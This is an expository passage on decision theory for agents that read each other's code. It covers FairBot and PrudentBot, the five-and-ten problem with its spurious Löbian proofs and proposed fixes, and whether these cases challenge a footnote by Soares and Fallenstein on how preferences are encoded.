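Other programs also cooperate by reading their opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it but would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, whereas FairBot cooperates and gets 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that tries to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This program, FairBot and PrudentBot all cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

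### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem causes trouble when an agent tries to prove things about its own act. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what it will get if it takes each sum, and then takes the sum that it has proved to be better. Taking $10 seems the obvious result, but consider the statement P:

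"If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Its program then makes it take $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can establish this by reasoning about its own code.
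5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes $5 because it has proved that $10 would be worse, and the statement about $10 is true only because the agent takes $5. The proof contains no false statement. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $10" is also true, for the same reason as in step 3, so the agent can't decide which sum to take by checking whether such statements are true.

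*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects to the move from "P is provable" to "the agent takes $5". The agent's search might first find a proof that taking $10 gives $10, and the agent would then take the $10. The argument is complete only if the agent can prove that its own search would act on the proof of P. We could write a program that acts only on a proof of P, but it would not compare its options and could never take $10.

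This is a good objection to the claim that every agent of this kind must take $5. But it also makes the encoding of the procedure more important, because two programs with the same rule and utilities might take different sums if they search through proofs in a different order.

One repair is to make the agent defy proofs about what it will do. For example, the agent could first look for a proof that it will take $5 and, if it finds one, take $10. A sound proof system then can't prove that the agent will take $5, because the agent would make that false. Finding P no longer ensures that the agent takes $5, so step 1 fails. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent without this safeguard could take the worse sum whether it found the spurious proof itself or an adversary supplied it.

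Another post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, suggests that the agent reason about two modified copies of itself, one that takes $5 as soon as it reaches this decision and one that takes $10. The agent can easily prove what each copy would get, and it then does what the more successful copy does. This solves the problem but closely resembles CDT, since it changes only the act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, the opponent would still be running the original program, so the agent would favour defecting.

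Making the agent uncertain isn't enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still reason spuriously about the case in which it does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar difficulty for agents that use a *logical inductor*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent that always takes $5 never observes what happens when it takes $10, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about that choice.

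### Whether these cases refute the footnote

The footnote concerns only the encoding of preferences, and Soares and Fallenstein don't claim in it that this encoding never affects behaviour.

Replacing the variety-seeking traveller's utilities with daily rewards creates an agent with different preferences. This may be a serious mistake, but EDT and CDT would still disagree, because either the traveller or the new agent could face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are histories it ranks in the required order.

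Blume and colleagues' work challenges the footnote's assumption more than its claim. To say that an agent has a utility function over outcomes, we must first decide which descriptions refer to the same outcome. Descriptions can also affect whether an agent sees a puzzle. If an agent doesn't realise that its opponent's program is a copy of its own, it may think the opponent is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent itself does, and EDT will then favour defecting too. But this agent lacks a belief about its opponent, and its preferences haven't changed.

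Boris is the clearest counterexample to the idea that rescaling utilities is always harmless, because he stores the same preferences over trips as Ada but acts differently. He is not a counterexample to the footnote, because he and Ada would both still have to decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. A high enough penalty for thinking might stop an agent from considering that question, but it wouldn't determine how many boxes the agent should take.

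When programs read each other, the encoding that matters is mainly the procedure's. IsMeBot responds to how its opponent stores utilities only because the utilities are part of the code, and it responds to comments for the same reason.

The five-and-ten problem supports the footnote. It requires only that the agent prefer $10 to $5 and $5 to nothing, so a ranking alone creates the same difficulty as a utility function. The fixes change how the agent searches for proofs or what it tries to prove, without changing its preferences.
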